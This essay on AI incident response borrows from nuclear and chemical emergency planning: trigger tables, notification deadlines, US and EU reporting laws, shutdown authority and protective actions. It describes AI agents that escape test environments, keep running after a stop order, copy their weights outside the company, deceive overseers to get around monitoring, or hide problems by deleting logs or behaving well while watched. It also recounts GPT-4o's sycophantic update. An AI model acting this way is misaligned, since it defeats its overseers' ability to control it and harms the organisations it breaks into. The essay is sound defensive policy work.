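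In its 2024 revision, NEI changed the nuclear triggers so that fewer events lead to a declaration. A tornado that strikes the site without damaging anything important no longer counts as an unusual event, and neither does a failed automatic shutdown if operators promptly shut the reactor down another way. NEI also lowered some conditions from alert to unusual event, because an alert calls in the full emergency organisation. NEI represents the companies that pay for these call-ins, so it has an interest in reducing them, but its reasons for the individual changes are mostly sensible and the regulator accepted the revision.

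Other changes made the triggers easier to use. NEI dropped one that depended on a water sample, because the sample could take several hours to collect and analyse. It removed another after exercises with simulated attacks showed that overlapping triggers confused the people classifying the emergency. At some plants, the instruments for one water-level trigger couldn't read low enough, so pressurised-water plants will now watch instead for the loss of cooling flow that follows a drop in water level.

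According to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, no US plant has had a general emergency, the highest level on the scale, since the criteria were introduced after Three Mile Island. Exercises are therefore the only evidence of whether American operators would declare one in time.

### Severity levels for AI incidents

A national standards committee issued China's emergency guidelines for generative AI, which set four severity levels, in September 2025. Zhang and colleagues trace the incident categories to an existing national cybersecurity incident standard, GB/T 20986-2023. That standard grades an incident by the importance of what it affects, the losses to the business and the harm to society. If the AI guidelines grade severity in the same way, their levels measure consequences, which staff may not know until hours or days later. Such levels can help officials decide how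 much of the government to involve, but night-shift staff need triggers they can read off a screen. The guidelines recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A provider could use that monitoring to declare an emergency, provided that it decides which readings correspond to which level.

In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to set clear indicators and severity scores for both control incidents and near-misses. They suggest scoring severity by what the agents did and how far those actions affected internal or external systems. Some of the practices they recommend may apply only above a certain severity, but they have left the scale for future work. Until they publish one, each developer has to create its own. Two companies could then give the same incident different scores, whereas NEI expects nuclear plants that use its template to classify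 similar events alike.

The agencies' definition of a control incident would also make a poor trigger, because it excludes actions that an attacker directed, and investigators may need days to rule out an attacker. Nuclear operators avoid this problem by declaring an emergency based on symptoms and looking for causes afterwards. An AI developer could likewise declare an emergency when an agent enters a system without permission, then investigate who or what sent it there.

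Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response to a loss of control, and no consistent approach to escalation in the companies' safety frameworks. They want developers to establish well-defined escalation protocols and train people to use them.

### What a model could do and what it is doing

The frameworks contain many thresholds, nearly all of them for capabilities. Under the EU's code of practice, companies define risk tiers by their models' measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. A Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and developers are supposed to check for this with tests of biological knowledge.

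An incident trigger has to be based on logs, alarms and reports from the running system, because capability tests show only what a model could do, not what is happening. If a test shows on Monday that a model is able to break into a hospital's network, the result will be the same on Tuesday whether or not the model is doing so. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim too much when they argue that running such tests at set intervals would give developers a "real-time indicator of catastrophic risk".

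A developer needs both capability thresholds and triggers based on observed events, and can use the thresholds to adjust the triggers. Just as a loss of power is more serious at a hot reactor than at a cold one, an unexplained connection to an outside computer is more worrying if the model behind it is skilled at hacking. Once a model crosses a capability threshold for cyberattack, its developer could assign the same connection to a higher emergency class.

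### Whether the warning signs are good enough

One objection to an AI matrix is that nobody understands the warning signs well enough to write one. Nuclear engineers know what happens to fuel when the water level drops, but AI researchers have no comparable understanding of a model that has started to deceive its overseers.

However, a developer can write a matrix without predicting how a model will go wrong. Much of the nuclear scheme is based only on which barriers have failed, and AI developers have barriers too. An agent has a permitted task, an environment that is supposed to contain it and an operator who can stop it. If the agent has left its environment or kept running after a stop order, a barrier has failed, whatever the cause. To cover signs that nobody has thought of, a developer can copy the nuclear trigger that lets the emergency director declare an emergency based on their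 own judgment.

The nuclear matrix was also unsettled at first. NEI has revised its template repeatedly, and people are still finding problems with the wording. In June 2026, Young submitted a query to the NRC about the trigger for a boiling-water reactor that won't shut down (*Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question*, 2026). The NRC's proposed rule of July 2026 would also remove emergency-planning language that the agency considers too prescriptive and less important to safety.

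The objection is partly right. Unlike a leaking pipe, a capable agent might conceal the problem by deleting a log or behaving well while a monitor is watching. Software barriers can also share a flaw and fail together. Developers can reduce the risk of concealment by keeping logs where agents can't alter them and by counting reports from outsiders as triggers. Even so, a matrix will be much better at catching an agent that breaks through a barrier than one that is quietly preparing to, which is a good reason not to rely on the matrix alone. A matrix is still useful, because without written triggers the person on duty has to make up the criteria for declaring an emergency on the spot.

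### Larkfield's trigger table

Larkfield, the fictional developer, lists its triggers on one page. It keeps the nuclear names for the emergency classes, but uses "site" to mean the company's own systems. All the indicators and numbers are illustrative.

| Class | First indicator | Second indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | The gateway blocks more than 20 attempts in an hour to reach addresses outside the 12 permitted services | The monitoring program sends no data for 15 minutes while agents are running |
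| Alert | The gateway log shows a completed connection to an address outside the 12 services | An outside organisation reports activity from Larkfield's IP addresses |
| Site area emergency | Logs show an agent using an outside system without permission | Agents are still running 5 minutes after staff order them to stop |
| General emergency | Agents continue to act on outside systems after staff close the gateway | Staff find a copy of the weights on a machine that Larkfield doesn't control |

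Either indicator is enough to declare the class. At the top of the table, Larkfield can no longer end the accident on its own, because closing the gateway has failed or a copy of the model is out of its reach.

On the Saturday night in question, the other company calls at 23:00. The call meets the second indicator for an alert, so the engineer on duty has until 23:15 to declare. She checks the gateway log to confirm the report and finds that agents have logged in to the caller's systems and to another company's. That meets the first indicator for a site area emergency, so she declares the higher class. She doesn't yet know how many agents are involved or why they did it.

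Larkfield's planners replayed three months of old logs to see how often each indicator would have gone off. An indicator that gives one false alarm in 1,000 days of a single agent's work will give about one a day at a company with 1,000 agents. The staff on shift can handle a false unusual event every day, but people called in from home every night would soon stop taking the indicator seriously.

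Some alarms will also come from Larkfield's own security tests, in which agents are meant to break into a mock network. NEI doesn't require a plant to declare an emergency for planned work at a reactor, as long as the work goes as planned and stays within the limits of the plant's licence. Larkfield has a similar exemption, but only for tests that staff have entered in the duty log beforehand. Without that condition, a tired engineer could too easily dismiss a real break-in as a test.

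The 15-minute limit may still be too long for software. If the agents keep running while the engineer uses all 15 minutes, they will take another 300 outside actions in Larkfield's likely case and 15,000 in its worst case.

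## Deciding who may act and who must be told

Declaring an emergency only helps once someone with authority acts on it and the people in danger hear about it. Late on a Saturday night, Larkfield's engineer may not know whether she is allowed to cut off 3 million users, or which of 54 contacts to phone first. Nuclear and chemical plants settle these questions in their emergency plans, which give the operator and the public authorities different powers.

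### The emergency director

When an emergency begins at a nuclear plant, the shift manager acts as emergency director until someone takes over. The 2015 draft of NRC and FEMA's *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2*, which sets criteria for emergency plans, gives the shift manager overall command and the power to approve the emergency class and authorise extra radiation doses for workers. A replacement should be ready in a support centre within 60 minutes of an alert, and a director should also be at work in a separate operations facility within 60 minutes of a site area emergency. A radioactive release could begin before they arrive, so the shift manager may have to make the most urgent decisions.

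The NRC's planning criteria don't let the director delegate certain decisions, including whether to notify the authorities outside the plant and which protective actions to recommend to them. A colleague can make the phone call once the director has decided to notify them. This makes one person clearly responsible, without having to wait for a committee or a lawyer at head office.

State and local officials receive the director's recommendation, decide whether to follow it, and give any order to the public, which the director cannot do. The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Classification Levels* (2024) tells residents to expect sirens and then instructions from government officials. Under federal rules (as reproduced on CustomsMobile), plans should also state who authorises an evacuation.

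This division slows the response somewhat, but it makes sense because officials know which bridge is closed and whether the schools are open, control the police, and don't lose money if the plant shuts down. A frontier developer can easily appoint an emergency director for every shift, but it has no equivalent of the county official who would turn a recommendation such as "hospitals that use our model should switch to their backups" into an order.

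### Permission to break the rules

A reactor's licence contains detailed operating limits, and in an unusual accident the safest action might violate one of them. The NRC (1982) proposed to clarify that operators could violate a limit in an emergency, noting that they had been reluctant to act in the past. The resulting rule, § 50.54(x) of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets an operator take reasonable action that departs from the licence if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would protect people adequately is "immediately apparent". Operators are therefore judged by what they could see at the time, even if investigators later find a better option.

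A licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that no one of lower rank may approve it. Senior operators work in the control room, so they can make the decision there. The plant must then report the departure to the NRC within an hour.

Frontier developers have no operating licence of this kind, but their staff have other reasons to hesitate. The company may have promised customers uninterrupted service, or require several approvals for any change to a live system. Stopping a training run can waste a lot of money. A developer could write its own version of § 50.54(x), under which the engineer on duty may break such rules to stop agents from harming outsiders, as long as she reports it within an hour. The permission should cover only actions that restrict the system,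 such as stopping agents or cancelling their passwords. It shouldn't allow an engineer to give a second group of agents wide access to chase the first.

### Shoreham

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, shows how much power outside authorities can have over an operator. According to Long Island Power Authority's *Shoreham Nuclear Plant Construction Completed*, its original cost estimate was $65 million. By the time the Long Island Lighting Company finished the plant in 1984, it had cost nearly $5.5 billion.

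The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island never opened commercially, largely because of a dispute over emergency planning. First Suffolk County and then the state refused to plan for evacuating or sheltering residents, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*. The officials argued that the island's geography made a safe evacuation impossible. The NRC would not issue an operating licence unless they approved a plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*.

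In October 1987 the NRC dropped its requirement that state and local governments take part, and the state responded by trying harder to close the plant. The company made a deal with Governor Mario Cuomo in 1989, and a state agency acquired Shoreham for one dollar. The reactor had run at 5 percent power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham*, but it never supplied electricity.

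The officials had a serious argument, since most people leaving Long Island by road have to go west through New York City. But many of Shoreham's opponents wanted it closed anyway, and the planning requirement gave them a way to do it. A law that made the release of an AI model depend on outside authorities' plans would give the model's opponents the same opportunity. The law would also have to name those authorities, because a model with users in a hundred countries has no obvious local government to do the planning, as Shoreham had in Suffolk County. Requiring one national agency to write the off-site plan would be more workable than giving a veto to every place where the model is used. The agency should also settle the plan before a developer spends billions on training.

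### Who commands at a chemical plant

During a chemical accident in the United States, an incident commander directs the response at the scene. The commander may be a plant employee at first and a fire officer once the fire service arrives. The local emergency planning committee writes the community's plan but doesn't run the response. The plan must name a community coordinator and one for each facility, who decide when to put the plan into effect.

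Under Seveso III, each EU country designates the authority that writes the off-site plan. The plan must identify who may start the emergency procedures and who will coordinate action outside the site.

A chemical plant manager can hand over command to firefighters because they train for chlorine leaks. No public service has people who could take charge of a frontier developer's AI agents. For now, command would have to stay with the company, and officials would depend on its information even more than they do at a reactor.

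### How quickly plants must raise the alarm

US nuclear operators must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The rules also allow 15 minutes for declaring the emergency and 15 for the first public warning, so people might not hear about it until 45 minutes after the first indications appear.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the operator must call the NRC immediately after notifying the state and local authorities, and no later than one hour after declaring the emergency. For an alert or anything more serious, it must also switch on a data link to the NRC within that hour.

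During the emergency, the operator must also immediately report any worsening, any change of emergency class and how well its protective measures are working. It must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". AI developers should copy this requirement, because in the first hours of an incident their staff may understand very little of what the agents are doing and may be inclined to delay reporting until they do.

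These reports are meant to be useful during the accident. The NRC says it may have to act at once to protect the public, or may need accurate information to respond to public concern. When it wrote reporting rules for stored nuclear fuel, some commenters objected that a four-hour deadline was too long if local authorities had to protect people. The NRC agreed that emergencies needed immediate reports (Federal Register, 1994) and required a call to the NRC within one hour of an emergency declaration, after the call to state and local authorities.

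Chemical companies in the United States must report a release above the reportable quantity immediately to the local committee's coordinator, the state commission and, for many substances, the federal National Response Center. The caller gives the substance, the estimated amount, the time, the known health risks and the precautions people should take, including evacuation. The company sends a written report later. Seveso III requires operators to inform the authorities "as soon as practicable" after a major accident.

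The 1986 convention on early notification requires governments to report a nuclear accident "forthwith" but sets no deadline in minutes. If a radioactive release may affect other states, the government must tell them, directly or through the IAEA, the accident's nature, time and location. Each government also names a contact point that is available at all hours.

### What AI developers must report

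AI developers have much longer to report an incident. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Event | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | 15 minutes; 1 hour | State and local authorities; NRC | Any declared emergency | Since the 1980s |
| US chemical plants | Immediately | Local and state bodies; National Response Center | Release above the reportable quantity | Since the 1980s |
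| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Serious incident | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | Critical safety incident | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | Critical safety incident | 1 January 2027 |
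| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | Critical safety incident | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks from 2028 |

Under the EU code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach includes the theft of a model's weights, or the model itself transferring them out of the developer's systems. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

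The state laws share a model. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains its reporting rules. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

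Both New York's text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- someone accesses, alters or removes a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
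- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

A developer could have a grave emergency that meets none of these definitions. If a thief copies a model's weights but hasn't yet hurt anyone with them, the first definition doesn't apply. If agents break into 200 companies and cause $50 million in damage, the second and third don't apply. Only the fourth can apply before any harm occurs, and staff may need a long investigation to establish that a model deceived them.

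The deadlines are also far too long for an emergency call. A nuclear operator has 15 minutes to make one, while New York gives AI developers 72 hours and California gives them 15 days. New York's 72 hours begin only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, and by then the agents may have finished whatever they were doing.

These laws mainly help regulators learn from incidents rather than summon help. New York's office will publish anonymised findings every year from 2028, and Illinois will do the same from 2029. For that purpose, an accurate report after three days is more useful than a confused one after 15 minutes. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger comes closer to summoning help, since the developer must tell an authority such as the police. But the developer has to work out which authority is appropriate. The rule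 also doesn't require that authority to have prepared anything, whereas a county near a reactor has sirens and evacuation routes ready before an accident is reported.

The state laws' incident-reporting rules don't require a developer to warn the organisations its agents have broken into. Voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers some of this gap by advising developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, still considers victims dangerously exposed, which is a reasonable worry as long as no law requires the warning.

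A national reporting law could replace the separate state deadlines. New York may accept federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, and Illinois must designate such rules where they exist. As of July 2026, however, Congress had not agreed on a federal framework, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A uniform 24-hour deadline would clearly help regulators, especially if it covered stolen weights and break-ins that had not yet injured anyone. But the deadline for nuclear plants is 15 minutes, so AI developers would also need a separate duty to call the people who can limit the damage.

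### Who can order an AI system stopped

The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to products on the market, so they would do little about agents that escape from an internal test.

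The US government has already used an export-control directive to take AI models offline. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress from California, recounts that the Commerce Department issued the directive on 12 June 2026, after the government concluded that the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were inadequate. The models were withdrawn, and access later resumed. Lieu calls the directive a blunt trade instrument with no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

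Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to replace such improvisation. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all or some of its users, and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

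After a covered incident, the secretary, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to take proportionate action. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

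The bill has two weaknesses as an emergency measure. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident, so the secretary might learn of it long after an order could help. The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", although Lieu's main argument for it is the July incident, in which OpenAI's model escaped from a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ends when the model escapes. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and Congress should specify in the text whether the exclusion covers a model that escapes from a test.

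China's 2023 interim measures allow regulators to order a provider to suspend its generative AI service in serious cases. The country's national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security among the risks officials must prepare for.

A government can order a foreign company to stop its agents only through the business the company does in that government's own country. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. To be useful at any hour, such a channel needs a contact point that always answers and an agreed list of what to report, as the 1986 convention provides for nuclear accidents.

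### The case for and against government shutdown authority

The best argument for government authority is that a company may be unwilling to stop a model that earns most of its revenue, particularly while its competitors keep running theirs. The people at risk may not be its customers and may have no say in its decision. Without a procedure, a government will still act in a severe crisis, using whatever law is available, as the Commerce Department did in June. Lieu argues that procedures should be written before an emergency.

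Supporters also say that such powers would help the industry. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, quoted in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, predicts that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will ship faster and win customers in riskier markets. This is plausible, but it only supports being able to stop the agents. A company could build that ability without giving anyone else the right to order its use.

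There are also strong objections. Hospitals and power companies may depend on the model, so a hasty shutdown could injure more people than the incident. Officials would rely on the company's account of what its agents were doing. A government could also abuse the power to punish a company it disliked, and under the bill the order would stay in force during an appeal. An order also wouldn't affect a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer.

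Delay is probably the biggest problem. Before ordering anything, the secretary would have to hear of the incident, consult two other officials and conclude that the legal definition applied. If these steps took six hours, the agents in Larkfield's worst case would take another 360,000 outside actions.

Nuclear regulation suggests how to divide the authority. Control-room staff shut down a reactor in an emergency without asking the NRC, while the NRC can close a plant whose owner doesn't meet its requirements. Similarly, an AI developer's staff should be the first to stop its agents, and the government should be able to step in if the company refuses or can't be trusted to restart safely. The most useful part of the Lieu–Moran bill for the first hours of an incident is therefore the requirement that companies be able to shut down their models. The power to order a shutdown is also worth having,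 provided officials have the milder options and know in advance which essential services depend on each model.

### Larkfield's roles and call list

Larkfield's plan makes the engineer on duty the emergency director until a senior manager relieves her, which should take no more than an hour. The company has decided in advance who may do what:

| Decision | Who may make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
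| Declare an emergency | Emergency director | May not delegate it |
| Notify and advise outsiders | Emergency director | May not delegate the decision; a colleague makes the calls |
| Stop test agents or close the gateway | Any engineer on shift | Tells the director immediately |
| Suspend the public service | Emergency director | Warns the 40 urgent customers first, unless waiting would put more people at risk |
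| Restart the agents | Chief executive and head of security, jointly | Only after staff have found and fixed the cause |

Under the plan, staff may break customer contracts and internal approval rules to stop agents that are acting on outside systems, and the company won't discipline anyone for a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong. Stopping the agents is easier to authorise than restarting them, because a mistaken stop in the test environment loses only some work.

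The engineer declares a site area emergency at 23:10. She can't run the response and talk on the phone at the same time, so a colleague makes the calls. At three minutes each, 54 calls would take 2 hours and 42 minutes, and only five would fit into the first 15 minutes. The order therefore matters:

1. **By 23:25.** The two companies whose systems the agents are known to have entered, the company that hosts Larkfield's servers, the national cybersecurity agency, and the senior manager who will take over as director.
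2. **By 00:10.** The 12 permitted outside services, because the agents may have used them to reach others.
3. **Before any suspension of the public service.** The 40 urgent customers, by automatic text message, with a phone call to each hospital that doesn't reply.

As more victims appear in the logs, the colleague calls them too. If the list has no contact for an organisation, she tries its public security address and asks the national agency to help reach it.

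Larkfield's lawyers approved the first message months ago, so staff can send it without waking them. The message gives the time of the first known intrusion, the addresses the agents are using, what the recipient should block and which passwords to change. It also has a line for what Larkfield doesn't yet understand. Recipients on the list can check the message by calling a number Larkfield gave them in advance, because a criminal could send a fake warning to make a company disconnect its systems.

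The legal reports can wait until morning. Nobody has been hurt and the logs show no sign of deception, so Larkfield probably owes no report to California, New York or Illinois. But it has signed the EU code, so if its lawyers decide that the break-ins count as a serious cybersecurity breach, it must report to the AI Office by Thursday.

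## Preparing the protective actions

The plan needs protective actions as well as warning calls, since a call alone doesn't stop a leak or an AI agent. Planners choose these actions before an accident because each one does some damage of its own.

### Leaving or staying indoors

Around a reactor, officials mostly choose between evacuation and sheltering. People who shelter go indoors, close the windows, turn off the heating or air conditioning and wait for instructions. Depending on the building, this can cut their radiation dose by up to 80 percent compared with standing outside. But they usually have to leave once the radioactive cloud has passed.

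The choice depends largely on the evacuation time estimate, which is how long people would need to leave an area. US operators must use these estimates when they recommend protective actions. The 2011 supplement to the NRC's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* bases decisions on the time the first 90 percent of residents need to leave. The last tenth, including some farmers, take disproportionately long, and basing advice on their evacuation time would increase the total dose to the public. Planners still have to get everyone out, including people who need help. In a telephone survey, about 6 percent of residents near plants lived outside an institution and had a disability or similar need, but fewer than a third of them had registered for assistance.

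The supplement includes a decision chart, which each plant adapts with its local officials. In most general emergencies it leads to a staged evacuation:

1. Everyone within 2 miles of the plant leaves. People 2 to 5 miles away in the downwind direction shelter, and everyone else in the ten-mile zone follows the news and stays off the roads.
2. When the estimated time for the inner area has passed, people in the downwind area leave too, if the emergency is still going on.
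3. Officials extend the evacuation only to places where doses could exceed the protective action guides.

Staging the evacuation keeps the roads clear for the people closest to the reactor. If snow has closed the roads, or the police haven't yet set up traffic control, people within 2 miles also shelter first.

The advice changes if the core has lost its cooling and the containment has failed, because a large release could begin within about an hour. At plants where 90 percent of people in the 10-mile zone can leave in about three hours, evacuation is still the better choice. At other plants, people within 2 miles should evacuate only if 90 percent of them can leave in two hours, and people 2 to 5 miles downwind only if 90 percent of them can leave in three hours. People farther out should shelter first.

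Suppose such an accident happens in a 5 mph wind, and the operator and officials use all 45 minutes that the rules allow for declaring the emergency and warning the public. Suppose also that 90 percent of people in the 2-to-5-mile area can leave in two hours at a rural plant, but need five hours at a plant near a city.

| Time since the first indications | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:45 | Residents hear the warning |
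| 1:00 | The release begins |
| 1:24 | The cloud reaches 2 miles |
| 2:00 | The cloud reaches 5 miles |
| 2:45 | 90 percent have left the area near the country plant |
| 5:45 | 90 percent have left the area near the city plant |

Near the city, people would still be in traffic almost four hours after the cloud had crossed the whole area, so they should shelter. Near the country plant, the evacuation finishes 45 minutes after the cloud arrives, but under the NRC's limits residents should still leave. This is because many of them will get out before the cloud arrives, while those who shelter receive some dose through the walls and then have to drive out over contaminated ground. The NRC based its advice on computer calculations that compared the options for different accidents, evacuation speeds and weather. The results show which option is better on average, but don't guarantee that either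 is safe.

Iodine tablets are only a supplement to both options. The NRC wants residents to know that they should still be safe if they can't find their tablets, so nobody should delay evacuating to search for them.

### Closing valves at a chemical plant

People have even less time after a chlorine release. In the EPA's worst-case scenario, which assumes a light wind, the gas would reach a house half a mile away in about nine minutes, so sheltering is often the only realistic choice.

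Staff at a chemical plant can do more at the source. If a broken pipe is leaking 200 pounds of chlorine a minute and someone closes an isolation valve between the pipe and the tank after two minutes, about 400 pounds escape instead of the tank's entire contents.

Stopping the whole process is slower and can itself be dangerous. Some reactions overheat if the cooling pumps stop, and liquid trapped between two closed valves can expand and burst the pipe. Engineers therefore work out the order of the shutdown steps in advance, since staff couldn't safely do this during a leak.

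### Attaching actions to classes

Emergency plans for nuclear plants assign the less disruptive actions to the lower emergency classes. In a site area emergency, many local authorities plan to sound the sirens, close schools and parks, and get hospitals ready to move patients. The NRC reviewed the site area emergencies since 1980 and found that none had required these precautions. It still considers them prudent. This is reasonable because closing a school for a day causes little disruption and gives the people who take longest to move a head start.

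Officials normally reserve evacuation for a general emergency. The NRC's research found that evacuations seldom injure the public, but it predates Fukushima, where the evacuation itself caused deaths. Also, if the wind keeps turning and officials keep adding areas to the evacuation, people may stop trusting them, and more will leave without being told to. Where winds shift, planners may include more of the surrounding area from the start.

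The operator and the officials settle these trade-offs while they write the plan. In a general emergency, the operator sends its recommendation with the first notification, without stopping to consult anyone.

### What an AI developer can do

A frontier developer can also take protective actions. The table lists seven in rough order of severity, which depends mostly on how many people outside the company each one affects. The times are estimates, except the one for returning to an earlier model, and a developer would have to measure its own.

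| Action | What it stops | Time needed | What it breaks | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a run | The agents or training job in question | Seconds to minutes | Unfinished work | Resume from a saved state |
| Revoke credentials | Access through the agents' passwords and keys | Minutes to hours | Other software that uses the same keys | Issue new keys |
| Cut network access | Traffic in and out of the agents' environment | Minutes | Work that needs outside services | Reopen one route at a time |
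| Restrict users | Suspected accounts, or everyone the company hasn't vetted | Minutes for known accounts, days to vet new ones | Legitimate users' work | Restore accounts after review |
| Return to an earlier model | Faults that came with the new version | About a day | Products built around the new version | Release a corrected version |
| Lock up the weights | Further copying | Hours | Research, repairs and new servers | Restore access person by person |
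| Withdraw the service | All use through the developer's servers | Minutes to hours | Everything that depends on the model | Reopen to a few customers at a time |

Staff should pause agents without deleting them, because investigators need the evidence. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, proposes that a company spend the first six hours securing logs, recording which model versions were involved and pausing access where possible, before it settles on an explanation. This is good advice, but Xiyue leaves it to officials to decide, on the second day, whether to warn other labs and affected software maintainers. Waiting that long may be acceptable when a model has written dangerous code in a test, but the second day is much too late if agents are already inside other companies' systems.

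NIST, NSA and CISA recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible. This also makes it easier to recover from this kind of pause, because once staff have copied the evidence, they can throw the environment away and build a clean one.

Pausing AI agents isn't enough if someone or something else can still use their credentials. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, one of two critical infrastructure organisations that CISA tested quickly contained the first intrusion. The testers then continued as if an attacker were already inside, and found routes to privileged systems through trusted identities and badly configured cloud services. AI agents often rely on similar keys and delegated permissions. A developer should keep a list of every credential its agents can reach, so that staff don't have to compile one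 during an emergency.

Restrictions on users can be narrower than a ban. Tech Policy Press (2024) published a set of responses that also includes limiting how often people can query a model, disabling particular features and barring its use in areas such as critical infrastructure. If a criminal group is using a model for cyberattacks, the developer can block the group's accounts if it can identify them. Otherwise, the developer may have to limit access to customers it has already vetted.

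Restricting access to a model could lock out the people fighting the attack. SANS, which trains security staff, warns that a commercial model's safety controls may block a defender's material during a crisis. It advises companies to have another model approved and ready, since arranging one takes weeks. A developer could reduce the problem by listing the hospitals, utilities and security teams whose access it will restrict last.

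### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI has published the dates for one return to an earlier model. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it reinforced their doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened:

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
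- **Sunday 27 April.** After two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI began a full return to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

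The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the old version of GPT-4o back by Tuesday and that paying users were due to get it later that day. OpenAI had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

OpenAI did well to apply a quick partial fix before the slower complete one, much as officials tell people to shelter before evacuating them. But the company took longer to recognise the problem than to reverse it. Some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, and its release process had no test for sycophancy. A written trigger for action might have saved a day or two.

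A developer might roll back faster in a worse emergency if it accepted some instability. A day is still a sensible planning figure for a service of that size, but it is far too slow for a first response to agents that are breaking into other systems. The previous version also has to be safe. If it has the same fault, the developer will need to restrict or withdraw the service.

### When the weights are already out

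Every action in the table depends on the developer controlling the computers that run the model, and the developer loses that control once a thief copies the weights or the developer publishes them. Tech Policy Press acknowledges that its tools do little or nothing in this case. On this view, an emergency plan is useless for the worst accidents because no plan can recall the weights.

Nobody can recapture a cloud of chlorine either, which is largely why off-site plans exist to protect the people in its path. Plans for AI incidents can take the same approach, with three main measures.

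**Warning those exposed.** On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use AI agents to automate parts of a cyberattack. It had already responded to numerous incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five of these tools, so stopping one would leave the others in use. The next day, the FBI promoted its own six-step programme for organisations (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

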